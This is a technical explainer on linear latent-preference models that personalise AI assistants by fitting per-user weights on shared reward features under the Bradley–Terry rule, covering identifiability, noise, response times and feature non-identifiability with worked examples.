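# Linear latent-preference models for personalised AI assistants

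## How a linear model turns a user's preferences into predicted choices

A linear latent-preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses from an AI assistant a particular person will choose. Every response has a numerical score on each of several criteria, such as brevity or formality. The criteria are the same for everybody, but each person has their own weights on them. Multiplying each score by the person's weight for that criterion and adding the results gives that person's reward for the response. The person is more likely to choose the response with the higher reward. The weights are called "latent" because researchers can't observe them and have to infer them from the person's choices between responses.

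Researchers have adopted these models to personalise assistants built on large language models. The need arises from how developers train those assistants.

### Training on comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read a prompt and two or more responses, and mark the response they prefer. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score higher. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe* that comparisons are useful for qualities such as helpfulness or coherence because people can say which of two outputs is better even when nobody can easily write down the correct one.

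Going from "better" and "worse" to numbers takes a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r for the reward. The probability that a person chooses y over y′ is then

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

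The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Under this rule, people usually pick the response with the higher reward, and they make more mistakes when the two rewards are close. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

### One reward for people who disagree

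Ordinary RLHF uses a single reward function r for everyone. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which 51% of an assistant's users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer as often as users prefer it leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

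Suppose 51% of users always prefer one answer and 49% always prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer pleases the user in 51% of conversations, and giving each answer in proportion to its support does so in 0.51² + 0.49², or about 50%. An assistant that knew which user it was serving could reach 100%. Barreto and colleagues state the general result as a game. Let z_u be the probability that user u prefers response y to y′, and let E be the average over users. A player who must choose a response before seeing the user can match the user's preference with probability at most max(E[z_u], 1 − E[z_u]). A player who chooses after seeing the user can do so with probability E[max(z_u, 1 − z_u)], which is never smaller.

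Predicting each user's choice separately is often no more accurate than predicting the majority choice for everyone. Suppose every user picks y 51% of the time. The overall vote is 51 to 49, but y is still the best prediction for each user. The same is true if some users pick y with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.9. Personalisation improves accuracy on a given pair only when some users are more likely to pick y and others are more likely to pick the alternative.

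Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish users who are indifferent between two replies from users who have strong but opposing preferences. If 51% of votes favour one reply, the Bradley–Terry rule gives a reward difference of ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04, in both cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* makes the same point with an example in which one user wants a formal reply and another wants a casual one.

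In that 2026 paper's example, a single reward fitted to both users gives the two replies nearly equal scores and so satisfies neither user. To tell whether users disagree or just have no strong preference, a developer has to know which choices came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues therefore ask for an anonymous label for each rater (a person whose comparisons help train the system) to be added to the usual data.

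With such labels, a developer could in principle fit a separate reward model for each person, but this typically requires thousands of comparisons per user, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). The linear model is a compromise between a single reward model for everyone and a separate one for each person.

### Features, weights and the choice rule

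A reward feature φ_k(x,y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x on one criterion. There are K of them, and together they form the list φ(x,y). All users share the features. What distinguishes user u is a list of K weights, w_u, whose entries measure how much, and in which direction, that user cares about each feature. The user's reward is the weighted sum

r_u(x,y) = w_u·φ(x,y) = w_u1 φ_1(x,y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x,y).

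Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry rule gives the whole model in one line:

P(user u chooses y over y′) = σ(w_u·Δφ), where Δφ = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′).

Suppose a model has two features, brevity and formality, and a user, Ana, has weights (2, −1): she likes short answers and has a milder dislike of formal ones. She asks for a summary and sees two replies. The first is one unit briefer and half a unit more formal than the second, so Δφ = (1, 0.5). Her reward difference is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the model predicts that she will choose the briefer reply about 82 times in 100. Ben has the opposite weights, (−2, 1), so his reward difference is −1.5 and the model predicts that he will choose the briefer reply about 18 times in 100. Equal numbers of choices from Ana and Ben would split evenly between the replies, so a single reward fitted to the pooled choices would rate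 the replies as equally good, even though each user has a clear favourite.

The prediction depends only on the feature difference Δφ. If both replies are equally polite, Ana's choice between them gives no information about how much she values politeness.

The overall size of the weights also affects how consistently the model predicts a person will choose. Doubling Ana's weights to (4, −2) leaves her tastes unchanged but raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.95. Halving the original weights lowers it to 0.68. Some versions of the model separate tastes from consistency. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses non-negative weights that sum to one and divides the reward difference by a separate number, the temperature τ, which sets how consistent the choices are.

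Bose and colleagues also require non-negative weights that sum to one, which rules out Ana's −1 on formality. Adding a feature called informality, equal to minus formality, gets around this. Ana then puts weight on brevity and informality, and her predictions stay the same once the features are on a suitable scale. However, the list of features is longer. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using 60 artificial users with known and often opposed tastes. With one feature and weights of either sign, their method predicted 89% of held-out choices (comparisons not used in fitting). The method of Bose and colleagues predicted 51% with one feature, no better than guessing, and 89% with two. The methods differ in other ways too, but the sign restriction would explain a gap that closes with exactly one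 more feature.

Eldagla and colleagues write each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the population direction, which all users share, and δ_u is the user's personal deviation from it. Suppose the only users are Ana, with weights (2, −1) on brevity and formality, and Chloe, with weights (2, 1). The shared part is then (2, 0), because both want brevity equally and differ only over formality. If two replies differ only in length, the shared weights predict both users' choices as well as personal weights would. How much personal weights can improve predictions therefore depends on how much users' preferences differ from the shared part. In two datasets of real people's choices, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from the personal terms.

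### What "linear" means here

The reward is linear in the user's weights, but it can depend on the text in nonlinear ways because φ can be any function of the prompt and response. In current systems, φ is usually the output of a neural network.

A single weight on length cannot describe a user who wants replies of about 200 words and dislikes both shorter and longer ones. Two weights can, if the features are L and L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. His reward could be −(L − 2)², which equals 4L − L² − 4. The constant drops out of every comparison, so the weights (4, −1) describe him fully. He picks a 200-word reply over either a 100-word or a 300-word one with probability 0.73. Somebody who wants 500 words has the weights (10, −1) on the same features.

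Features can depend on the prompt. A person may want short answers to work emails and long ones to questions about history. Since the user's weight vector w_u stays the same across prompts, the model can represent both preferences only if at least one feature depends on the type of prompt, such as a feature that measures brevity only in answers to emails.

Linearity makes the rate of exchange between features constant. For Ana, one unit of brevity makes up for two units of formality, however brief or formal the reply already is. This restriction makes estimation much easier. Once the features are fixed, finding a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, a problem that Barreto and colleagues note is convex and well understood.

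### Why the number of features has to be small

The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of shared features does not, on its own, rule out any set of preferences. For any N people, feature 1 can be the first person's reward function, feature 2 the second person's, and so on, with each person given a weight of 1 on their own feature and 0 on the rest. The model then fits all N people exactly, but it is equivalent to N separate reward models. Barreto and colleagues warn that training with too many features and too flexible a network may, in effect, produce an independent model for each rater.

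The assumption becomes restrictive when K, the rank of the model, is far smaller than the number of users. A table of rewards for 1,000 users and 10,000 responses holds 10 million numbers. A model with eight features has to reproduce them all from 8,000 user weights and 80,000 feature scores, less than 1% as many numbers, which is impossible for most tables.

A small K also ties a person's choices together. Return to brevity and formality, and consider three pairs of replies with these feature differences:

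| Pair | Δφ (brevity, formality) | Ana's reward difference | Probability that Ana picks the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Q | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 |
| R | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The feature difference for R equals that for P minus that for Q, so every user's reward difference on R must equal their reward difference on P minus the one on Q, whatever their weights. A user who chose like Ana on P and Q but chose the first reply in R 70% of the time would contradict the model. Any three pairs obey some relation of this kind when there are two features, but they need not when there are three.

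The model can also be tested on new users. Barreto and colleagues distinguish between predicting new choices by the raters who supplied the training data and predicting choices by people outside that group. The first task is easier because features that only encode each rater's quirks can be enough. For the second, a few features learned from the raters must also describe new users, with only the weights fitted to each person. The testable claims are therefore that K is small and that the features carry over to new users.

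### Where the model came from

Economists used models of this form long before language models existed. Daniel McFadden recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), that until the 1960s applied work mostly explained market-level data through a "representative agent", an imaginary consumer standing for the whole market. A single reward model for all users works in much the same way. McFadden's alternative, which he describes in ACCESS Magazine, began with the attributes of each option, such as its cost, and a distribution of tastes across people. Drawing on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, he derived the probability of each choice from these. The resulting multinomial logit model extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two options to any number. According to *Daniel L. McFadden*, the Nobel Prize organisation's page on him, his work helped to predict the use of public transport,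 among other things.

In a later version, mixed logit, the weights on the attributes vary from person to person. Kenneth Train's textbook traces its first applications to two 1980 studies of the demand for cars. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL models for discrete response*, proved that mixed logit can approximate, arbitrarily closely, any model in which people maximise a partly random utility. The proof assumes the modeller can add attributes, such as squares and products of the original ones. With a fixed list of K attributes and more than K + 1 options, the model may be unable to reproduce some patterns of choice, however tastes vary. Economists thus faced the same trade-off between a list long enough to fit everything and a short one that might be wrong.

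Economists could usually observe the features of each option, but work on recommending films and products inferred both the features and the users' weights on them from a table of users' scores for items. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, assumed that this table has low rank, meaning that each user's scores are a combination of a few lists of scores shared across users. They also assumed that users choose between items by the Bradley–Terry rule, and proved that pairwise choices alone are enough to estimate the table.

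This approach needs a fixed catalogue of items, which an assistant doesn't have. Bose and colleagues count the possible items as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length. Even at the low end of their range, with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments and texts 2,048 fragments long, that number has more than 9,000 digits. It is impossible to store a column for each item, so the features have to be a function that can compute scores for new text.

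Meanwhile, robotics researchers were learning each person's weights on hand-written features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had 15 licensed drivers choose between simulated manoeuvres. Their four hand-written features covered lane-keeping, speed, heading and distance from the other car, and a logistic rule linked rewards to choices. Adding one feature from a neural network improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%, so the hand-written features had evidently left something out. But Katz and colleagues trained the extra feature separately on each driver's answers, whereas a linear latent-preference model requires features that all users share.

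For language models, earlier methods did combine several rewards in a weighted sum, but, as Shenfeld and colleagues observe, they assumed that somebody had defined the rewards in advance and that users could state their own weights. In spring 2025 three groups dropped both assumptions. Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model; Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF and Bose and colleagues theirs LoRe. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that all three have the same architecture. The vocabulary differs, which can hide the likeness from someone who reads the papers side by side:

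| | Term for the reward features | User weights | Symbol for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | reward features | w_h, either sign | d |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | base reward functions | λ_i, either sign | J |
| Bose and colleagues | reward basis | w_i, non-negative, sum to one | B |

The groups also worked on different problems. Barreto and colleagues analysed how the error depends on the number of raters. Shenfeld and colleagues worked on stable training and on choosing informative questions for new users. Bose and colleagues built on the earlier research into users and items.

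The model has since spread quickly. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies it to image generators, again dividing the weights into a common part and a personal part. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) treats shared features with individual linear weights as the standard representation in personalisation research, but finds mixed evidence that such methods beat a single reward model.

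## What choices reveal about one user when the reward features are known

If a developer can compute the reward features φ(x,y) for any prompt and response, the only unknowns are one user's K weights. The evidence about them is a list of response pairs with the user's choice from each. Some weights remain unknown however many choices the user makes, so it helps to work out what unlimited choices would reveal before counting how many a developer needs.

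### What cancels

Anything that adds equally to the rewards of both responses drops out of the reward difference, so a developer can't learn from choices whether Ana thought both replies were excellent or both useless, or whether she is happier with the assistant than Ben is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) note that adding a constant to all of one user's item scores doesn't change that user's choice probabilities. They remove the ambiguity by assuming that each user's scores average zero, which doesn't change any ranking.

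A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether the question is about history, has the same value for both replies. Its entry in Δφ is always zero, so its weight can't be learned from the user's choices. This does no harm, because the weight never affects a choice.

Choices can reveal the constant if one of the options has a known reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons between sequences of actions whose rewards add up step by step. Unlimited choices determine the reward of every possible step if people can compare any stretch of behaviour with any other, including an empty one, whose reward is zero by definition. If people compare only complete sequences, their choices don't reveal a constant shift in reward. Comparisons between two replies to the same prompt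 have the same limitation, since neither reply has a known reward.

### The pairs must cover every direction

Imagine that a user could judge the same pair an unlimited number of times. The share of times she picked the first reply would give the exact probability p, and inverting the logistic function would give

w·Δφ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each pair thus gives one linear equation in the K unknown weights. These equations have a single solution, so the weights are identifiable, exactly when the feature differences that the user sees span all K dimensions. This requires K linearly independent differences, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise, some nonzero vector v has v·Δφ = 0 for every pair, and the weights w and w + v predict the same choices.

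Suppose the briefer reply is always the more formal one, so that every pair has Δφ = (1, 1) on brevity and formality. Ana, with weights (2, −1), has a reward difference of 2 − 1 = 1 and picks the briefer reply with probability 0.73. David likes formality but doesn't care about brevity, so his weights are (0, 1). His reward difference is also 1, so he picks the briefer reply with the same probability. More choices between pairs of this kind would not tell them apart. If they instead choose between a brief, casual reply and a long, formal one, then Δφ = (1, −1). Ana's reward difference is 3 and David's is −1, so Ana picks the brief reply with probability 0.95 and David with probability 0.27.

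A developer can easily end up with such data. If the language model that writes the replies becomes formal whenever it is brief, its pairs of replies will never separate brevity from formality. The choice of prompts can cause the same problem. A feature that measures brevity only in emails is zero for all other replies, so a user who has never compared two emails could have any weight on it.

### How precisely the data determine the weights

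Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this condition into an error bound. They assume that the features are known and have length at most L, that the weights have length at most B and sum to zero, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Let ŵ be the weights that make n observed choices most probable, and let Σ be the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the compared pairs. If Σ is invertible, which is the spanning condition again, then with probability at least 1 − δ

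‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C √((K + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

and C is a constant. The restriction that weights sum to zero suits models in which each item has a feature of its own, because adding a constant to every weight then changes nothing. With features such as brevity and formality the sum is meaningful (Ana's is 1), and the spanning condition does the work.

The error on the left is the root mean square error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs in the data, rather than the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. When every pair has Δφ = (1, 1), this error is zero between Ana's weights and David's. The theorem guarantees good predictions on pairs like those already compared. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that the ordinary distance shrinks at the same rate, 1/√n, if the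 smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above some positive constant.

That eigenvalue can be small even when the pairs span every dimension. Suppose the differences in brevity and formality each have a mean square of 1 and their product averages 0.9. The eigenvalues of Σ are then 1.9 and 0.1. Learning the difference between the two weights as precisely as their sum takes roughly 19 times as many comparisons.

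The constant γ is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of LB. It falls from 0.2 when LB = 1 to 0.007 when LB = 5, and this drop multiplies the number of comparisons in the guarantee by nearly 900. That is a worst case, but strong preferences do make estimation harder. A user with strong preferences makes the same choice nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from the choices how strong the preferences are.

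An assistant that acts on the estimates can also choose badly when coverage is poor. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, for any number of comparisons above one. Their remedy lowers each response's score by an amount that grows with the uncertainty about that response. In the same problem, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

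### Good predictions without the right weights

A developer may care only about predicting choices. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from recovering the weights, for users with non-negative weights that sum to one and features between 0 and 1. If users never make mistakes, a learner can keep its error rate on new pairs below ε with a number of comparisons proportional to (K + ln(1/δ))/ε. This holds for any source of pairs, even one whose feature differences do not span the feature space, provided the new pairs come from the same source. For example, if every pair has Δφ = (1, 1), any weights with the same sum as the user's predict every choice correctly, but they are no longer good enough once the assistant starts to produce different kinds of replies.

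Mistakes make prediction harder in the worst case. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can efficiently predict true preferences for every source of pairs under the Bradley–Terry rule, or under any other rule whose noise distribution is continuous at zero. Their proof uses a source that supplies only pairs so similar that each choice is nearly a coin flip. This limit is less serious than it sounds, because a wrong prediction on a near-tie leaves the user almost no worse off. They also show that efficient learning is possible if the features vary in every direction and are not tightly clustered.

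### Why mistakes carry information

Some inconsistency in a user's choices helps a developer recover the weights, because a user who never errs reveals only which reply has the higher reward. Ge and colleagues consider pairs in which one reply is higher on every feature. Since the weights are non-negative, every error-free user picks that reply, and no number of choices narrows down the weights. For example, on a pair with Δφ = (1, 0.5), users with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have reward differences of 0.95 and 0.55. Without mistakes, both pick the first reply every time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, they pick it 72% and 63% of the time, so enough repetitions would distinguish them. A developer who can design the pairs avoids this problem even with error-free users.

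Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for sequences of actions. Given unlimited choices with logistic noise of a known size, we can learn how much two sequences differ in reward, but if the choices are error-free we can learn only how the sequences rank. They warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

*As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) describes each error-free choice as showing which side of a flat boundary the user is on. In a linear latent-preference model, the boundary is the set of weights with w·Δφ = 0, which always passes through the origin. The weights w and 10w are on the same side of every such boundary, so even a complete set of error-free choices gives the direction of w but not its length. The paper studies users who prefer items close to an ideal point, and most boundaries in that model miss the origin. Choices can then reveal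 the length of the user's vector, but only because the model fixes a weight in advance, like the −1 on L² in the earlier example of users with an ideal reply length.

### Strong tastes or steady choices

Logistic noise reveals the size of the weights only relative to the size of the noise. Give each user a noise level s_u, so that

P(user u chooses y over y′) = σ(w_u·Δφ / s_u).

A careful user with mild tastes might have weights (1, −0.5) and a noise level of 0.5, while a careless user with strong tastes might have weights (4, −2) and a noise level of 2. Dividing the weights by the noise level gives (2, −1) for both users, so they make every choice with the same probability. Zhu and colleagues set the noise level to 1, so their method recovers w_u/s_u rather than w_u.

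The recovered weights, which are the user's true weights divided by the noise level s_u, are often enough. They give the same ranking of replies as the true weights and the same rate at which the user trades brevity for formality. They also predict choices correctly as long as the user stays equally careful. However, they can mislead a developer who compares or averages users. Suppose two users have opposite weights on formality, 1 and −1, with noise levels of 0.5 and 2. Their recovered weights are 2 and −0.5, which average 0.75 in favour of formality, although the true weights average zero. A change in carefulness can also look like a change in taste. If Ana starts answering in a hurry and her noise level doubles, all her recovered weights halve, as if she cared half as much about every feature.

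Choice modellers have long disputed whether data from many people can separate taste from noise. The generalised multinomial logit model gives each person a random scale that multiplies all of their random weights. Its supporters take its better fit as evidence that people differ in how consistently they choose. Critics answer that multiplying random weights by a random scale just produces another distribution of weights, and that the model fits better because this distribution is more flexible.

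Doubling both a user's weights w_u and noise level s_u changes no choice probability, however many people are in the data. If some people have large estimated weights on everything and others have small ones, the cause could be differences in noise or in how strongly people feel. Separating the two takes an extra assumption. *The Missing Coefficients* requires each person's weights to sum to one, so a person who cares intensely about every feature gets the same weights as a person who cares mildly about all of them, but a lower noise level. A developer could also assume that a user's tastes stay constant between a quiet session and a hurried one, which identifies the ratio of the two noise levels but not their absolute sizes.

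### Perfectly consistent answers

A finite number of choices can also leave a model with no best-fitting weight. Suppose the model has one feature, brevity, and a user picks the briefer reply in all five of her comparisons, each with Δφ = 1. A weight of 1 gives those five choices a probability of 0.21, a weight of 3 gives 0.78 and a weight of 10 gives 0.9998. A larger weight always fits better, so no finite weight fits best.

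With several features, the same thing happens whenever some set of weights gives the chosen reply the higher reward in every comparison. Doubling those weights makes every choice more probable. Statisticians call such data separable. If a new user has given at most K answers and their feature differences are linearly independent, some weights will fit any pattern of choices, so the data are separable. In a model with eight features, this can be true of the first eight answers.

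The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which in effect adds a prior belief that weights are close to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² when they fit a new user's weights, where the developer chooses β. For the user with five consistent choices, β = 1 gives a weight of 1.18 and a predicted probability of 0.76 that she picks the briefer reply next time. With β = 0.1, the weight is 2.82 and the probability is 0.94. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's setting. More data reduce the setting's influence slowly. With β = 1, twenty consistent choices raise the weight only to 2.13.

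A penalty also produces an answer when the pairs do not span the feature space, which can hide the problem. If all of Ana's pairs have Δφ = (1, 1), even unlimited choices reveal only that her weights sum to 1. A slight penalty then selects (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights with that sum, though her choices fit any other weights with that sum equally well. The selected weights predict a 50% chance that she picks a brief, casual reply over a long, formal one, when the true figure is 95%.

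### When people don't follow the choice rule

The results so far assume that each choice is an independent draw from the logistic rule with constant weights. Human behaviour is unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and how far the results still hold depends on which assumption fails.

Suppose Ana answers at random one time in ten because she hasn't read the replies. Pairs with true reward differences of 1, 3 and 6 then produce choice probabilities of 0.71, 0.91 and 0.95. A developer who inverts the logistic function gets reward differences of 0.89, 2.3 and 2.9, so the ratio of largest to smallest falls from six to about three. Because the developer estimates Ana's weights by combining reward differences from several pairs, this uneven compression can distort the ratios between weights as well as their size. But Ana still picks the better reply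 more than half the time. As long as the noise preserves that, her majority choices over a wide enough range of pairs determine the direction of her weights.

The noise can be non-logistic if the developer knows its true form. Ge and colleagues extend the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to any noise distribution F for which F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) stays above a positive constant for all z. For the logistic function, this expression falls towards zero as z grows, so the condition can hold only over a limited range of z. In their set-up, reward differences stay between −1 and 1 because the features lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to one.

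Dependence between a user's answers mostly affects how confident we can be in the estimate of her preferences. If she gives twenty answers but judges near-copies of the same five pairs, and repeats her earlier answer each time, she has given about as much evidence as five answers would. The estimate still approaches the truth as she judges new pairs, but a bound that treats the twenty answers as independent overstates its precision. Dependence does more harm if she changes an answer to stay consistent with an earlier one, because this shifts the choice probabilities.

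People may also favour whichever reply they see first. A developer can model this by adding a constant b to the reward difference, which is the same as adding a feature that is 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second, with weight b. This weight is identifiable if the order varies independently of the other features. If the shorter reply always comes first, the developer can't distinguish the effect of position from a preference for brevity. If the developer randomises the order but leaves b out of the model, the user's preferences appear weaker but keep their direction. For example, with a true reward difference of 1 and b = 1, the user chooses the higher-reward reply 69% of the time, compared with 73% if position had no effect.

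Length is harder to deal with, because a developer can't shuffle it between two replies. Suppose a user picks long replies because they look thorough, then regrets having to read them. If length is a feature, its weight combines her taste for length with this bias, and no set of choices can separate the two. If length isn't a feature, the bias distorts the weights of features that tend to accompany length, such as detail. The model can still predict what the user will pick, but what she picks is no longer the same as what serves her.

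A user's tastes may also change between sessions. Suppose Ana's weights are (2, −1) in half her sessions and (0, 1) in the rest. She then picks a brief, casual reply over a long, formal one 95% of the time in the first kind of session and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. A model fitted to the overall rate correctly predicts her average behaviour but doesn't describe her tastes in either kind of session. Recording when or where she made each choice would let a developer fit separate weights.

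### What response times and richer answers add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times give information that choices alone don't. Psychologists' standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence moves up and down at random while a person compares two options. Its average speed, called the drift, depends on the difference in reward between them. The person decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at a or −a. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so they take longer and choose more consistently. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that a common version of this model reduces exactly to the Bradley–Terry rule when the researcher ignores response times.

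*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies the model to linear rewards. With drift u = w·Δφ, the probability of choosing the first option is σ(2au) and the average decision time is (a/u)·tanh(au). Choices alone therefore reveal only 2aw, so the user's taste, w, can't be separated from their caution, a. If choices are coded as 1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals u/a, so choices and decision times together reveal w and a separately.

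A cautious user with u = 0.5 and a = 2 and a hasty user with u = 2 and a = 0.5 both choose the first option 88% of the time, but the cautious user takes 3.05 seconds on average and the hasty one 0.19 seconds. From the choices alone, a developer learns that au = 1 for both users. Dividing average choice by average time gives u/a = 0.25 for the cautious user and 4 for the hasty one. Multiplying by au then gives u² = 0.25 and u² = 4, so the developer recovers u = 0.5 and u = 2.

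This solves only part of the problem of separating taste from noise, because the calculation sets the random movement of the evidence to a standard size. Doubling the drift, the barrier and the random movement together changes neither the choices nor the times, so the data still can't show whether a person has strong tastes or clear perceptions. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, writes the drift as β times the difference in utility. If β differs between people, it confounds comparisons between them just as s_u does. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to estimate the average drift of people with different tastes, but that average equals the average taste only if everyone has the same β. *Time will tell* (2018) makes the weaker assumption that the drift points towards the better option. This gives the direction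 of a preference but doesn't put people on a common scale.

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. At a = 1 and u = 3, a user picks the first option 99.8% of the time. In the error formulas of *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, such a pair has a weight of 0.01 if the researcher uses choices alone, and at least 0.33 with times if all pairs are this lopsided. In the paper's simulations, based on three datasets of real people's choices and times, adding times consistently made it easier to find each person's best option. The simulated answers came from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant, so the simulations don't test whether people follow that model. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) offers estimators that also work with other models of decision time.

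This method is awkward to apply to assistants because it assumes that a person spends the same time taking in the options in every pair. Two 800-word replies take much longer to read than two 100-word ones, so reading time could bias the weights that concern length.

Ratings and sliders let users report directly how strongly they prefer one response to another, but they complicate the interface and take more effort. Ratings also have their own scale problem, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

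Asking users which features they liked can make up for pairs whose feature differences don't span the feature space. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which example they preferred and which of its features they preferred. On a pair with Δφ = (1, 1), Ana would say she likes the first reply's brevity and dislikes its formality, while David would mention only formality. Peng and colleagues also infer that features a person doesn't mention are irrelevant to the choice, and create new training pairs by swapping those features between the options. Swapping brevity in David's pair gives Δφ = (−1, 1) with the same choice, the comparison the original data lacked.

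In tasks about picking mushrooms and booking flights, the method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from choices alone did, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. However, the method relies on people having opinions about individual features. Peng and colleagues give the example of somebody who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view on the bounciness or colour of balls. Users must also be able to recognise the features, and features that a neural network learns may have no everyday description.

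## What choices reveal when features and user weights are both unknown

Developers rarely have a complete list of the features that users care about, so they usually learn the features φ and the weights w_u together, from comparisons by many raters. Even unlimited comparisons can't identify the individual features, because many different sets of features give exactly the same predictions once the weights change to match.

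### Different features, same predictions

Take any K×K matrix R that has an inverse. Replace the features φ by Rφ and each user's weights w_u by R⁻ᵀw_u, where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The reward is then

(R⁻ᵀw_u)·(Rφ) = w_uᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w_u·φ.

Every user's reward for every response is the same as before, and so is every choice probability.

To see what this does to the meaning of a feature, rotate brevity and formality into two new features:

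A = 0.8 × brevity + 0.6 × formality
B = −0.6 × brevity + 0.8 × formality

Replies that score high on A are brief and formal, like an official notice. Replies that score high on B are long and formal, like a solicitor's letter. The weights of the four users from earlier examples rotate in the same way:

| User | Weights on brevity and formality | Weights on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
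| Ben | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Chloe | (2, 1) | (2.2, −0.4) |
| David | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

If one reply is a unit briefer and half a unit more formal than another, it scores 1.1 higher on A and 0.2 lower on B. Ana's reward difference is 1 × 1.1 + (−2) × (−0.2) = 1.5, the same as with the original features. But her weights on the original features suggest that she cares most about brevity, while her weights on A and B suggest that she cares most about avoiding solicitors' letters. David seems to have one taste in the middle column and two in the last. Neither person's choices could show which description is right.

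R doesn't have to be a rotation. Suppose the developer keeps brevity as it is and replaces formality with the sum of brevity and formality. Ana's reward, 2 × brevity − formality, equals 3 × brevity − (brevity + formality), so her weight on brevity rises from 2 to 3 although that feature hasn't changed. David's weight on brevity goes from 0 to −1, as if he now disliked short replies. A user's weight on a feature therefore depends on which other features the developer chooses, even if everybody understands what that feature means.

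### What the data do determine

With enough variety in the data, unlimited comparisons determine each rater's reward difference between any two replies to the same prompt, in units of that rater's own noise. They also determine the space the features span, which is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights can produce. They don't determine individual features or weights. For example, brevity and formality span the same space as A and B, so both pairs fit the comparisons equally well. Eldagla and colleagues interpret only whole rewards, because a suitable R can make a learned feature resemble any named concept without changing any prediction.

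Some comparisons between users stay the same when the features change. Ben's weights are the exact opposite of Ana's in both columns of the table, and would be for any R. But the measured similarity between two users can change. Cosine is a common measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. The cosine between Ana's and Chloe's weights is 0.6 when the features are brevity and formality, but falls to 0.45 when they are brevity and the sum of brevity and formality, which gives weights of (3, −1) and (1, 1). A developer who groups similar users by their raw weights could therefore get different groups from two equivalent models. Comparing the users' predicted reward differences on a fixed set of pairs avoids this.

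The choice of features also affects predictions once a developer penalises large weights. When every pair Ana judged had Δφ = (1, 1), a slight penalty selected (0.5, 0.5) from all the weights that sum to 1, and so predicted a 50% chance that she picks a brief, casual reply over a long, formal one. If formality is measured in units half as large, every formality score doubles. The penalty then selects weights of 0.2 and 0.4, equivalent to (0.2, 0.8) in the old units, and the prediction drops to 35%, although only the units have changed. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the size of the reward direction, which doesn't depend on R.

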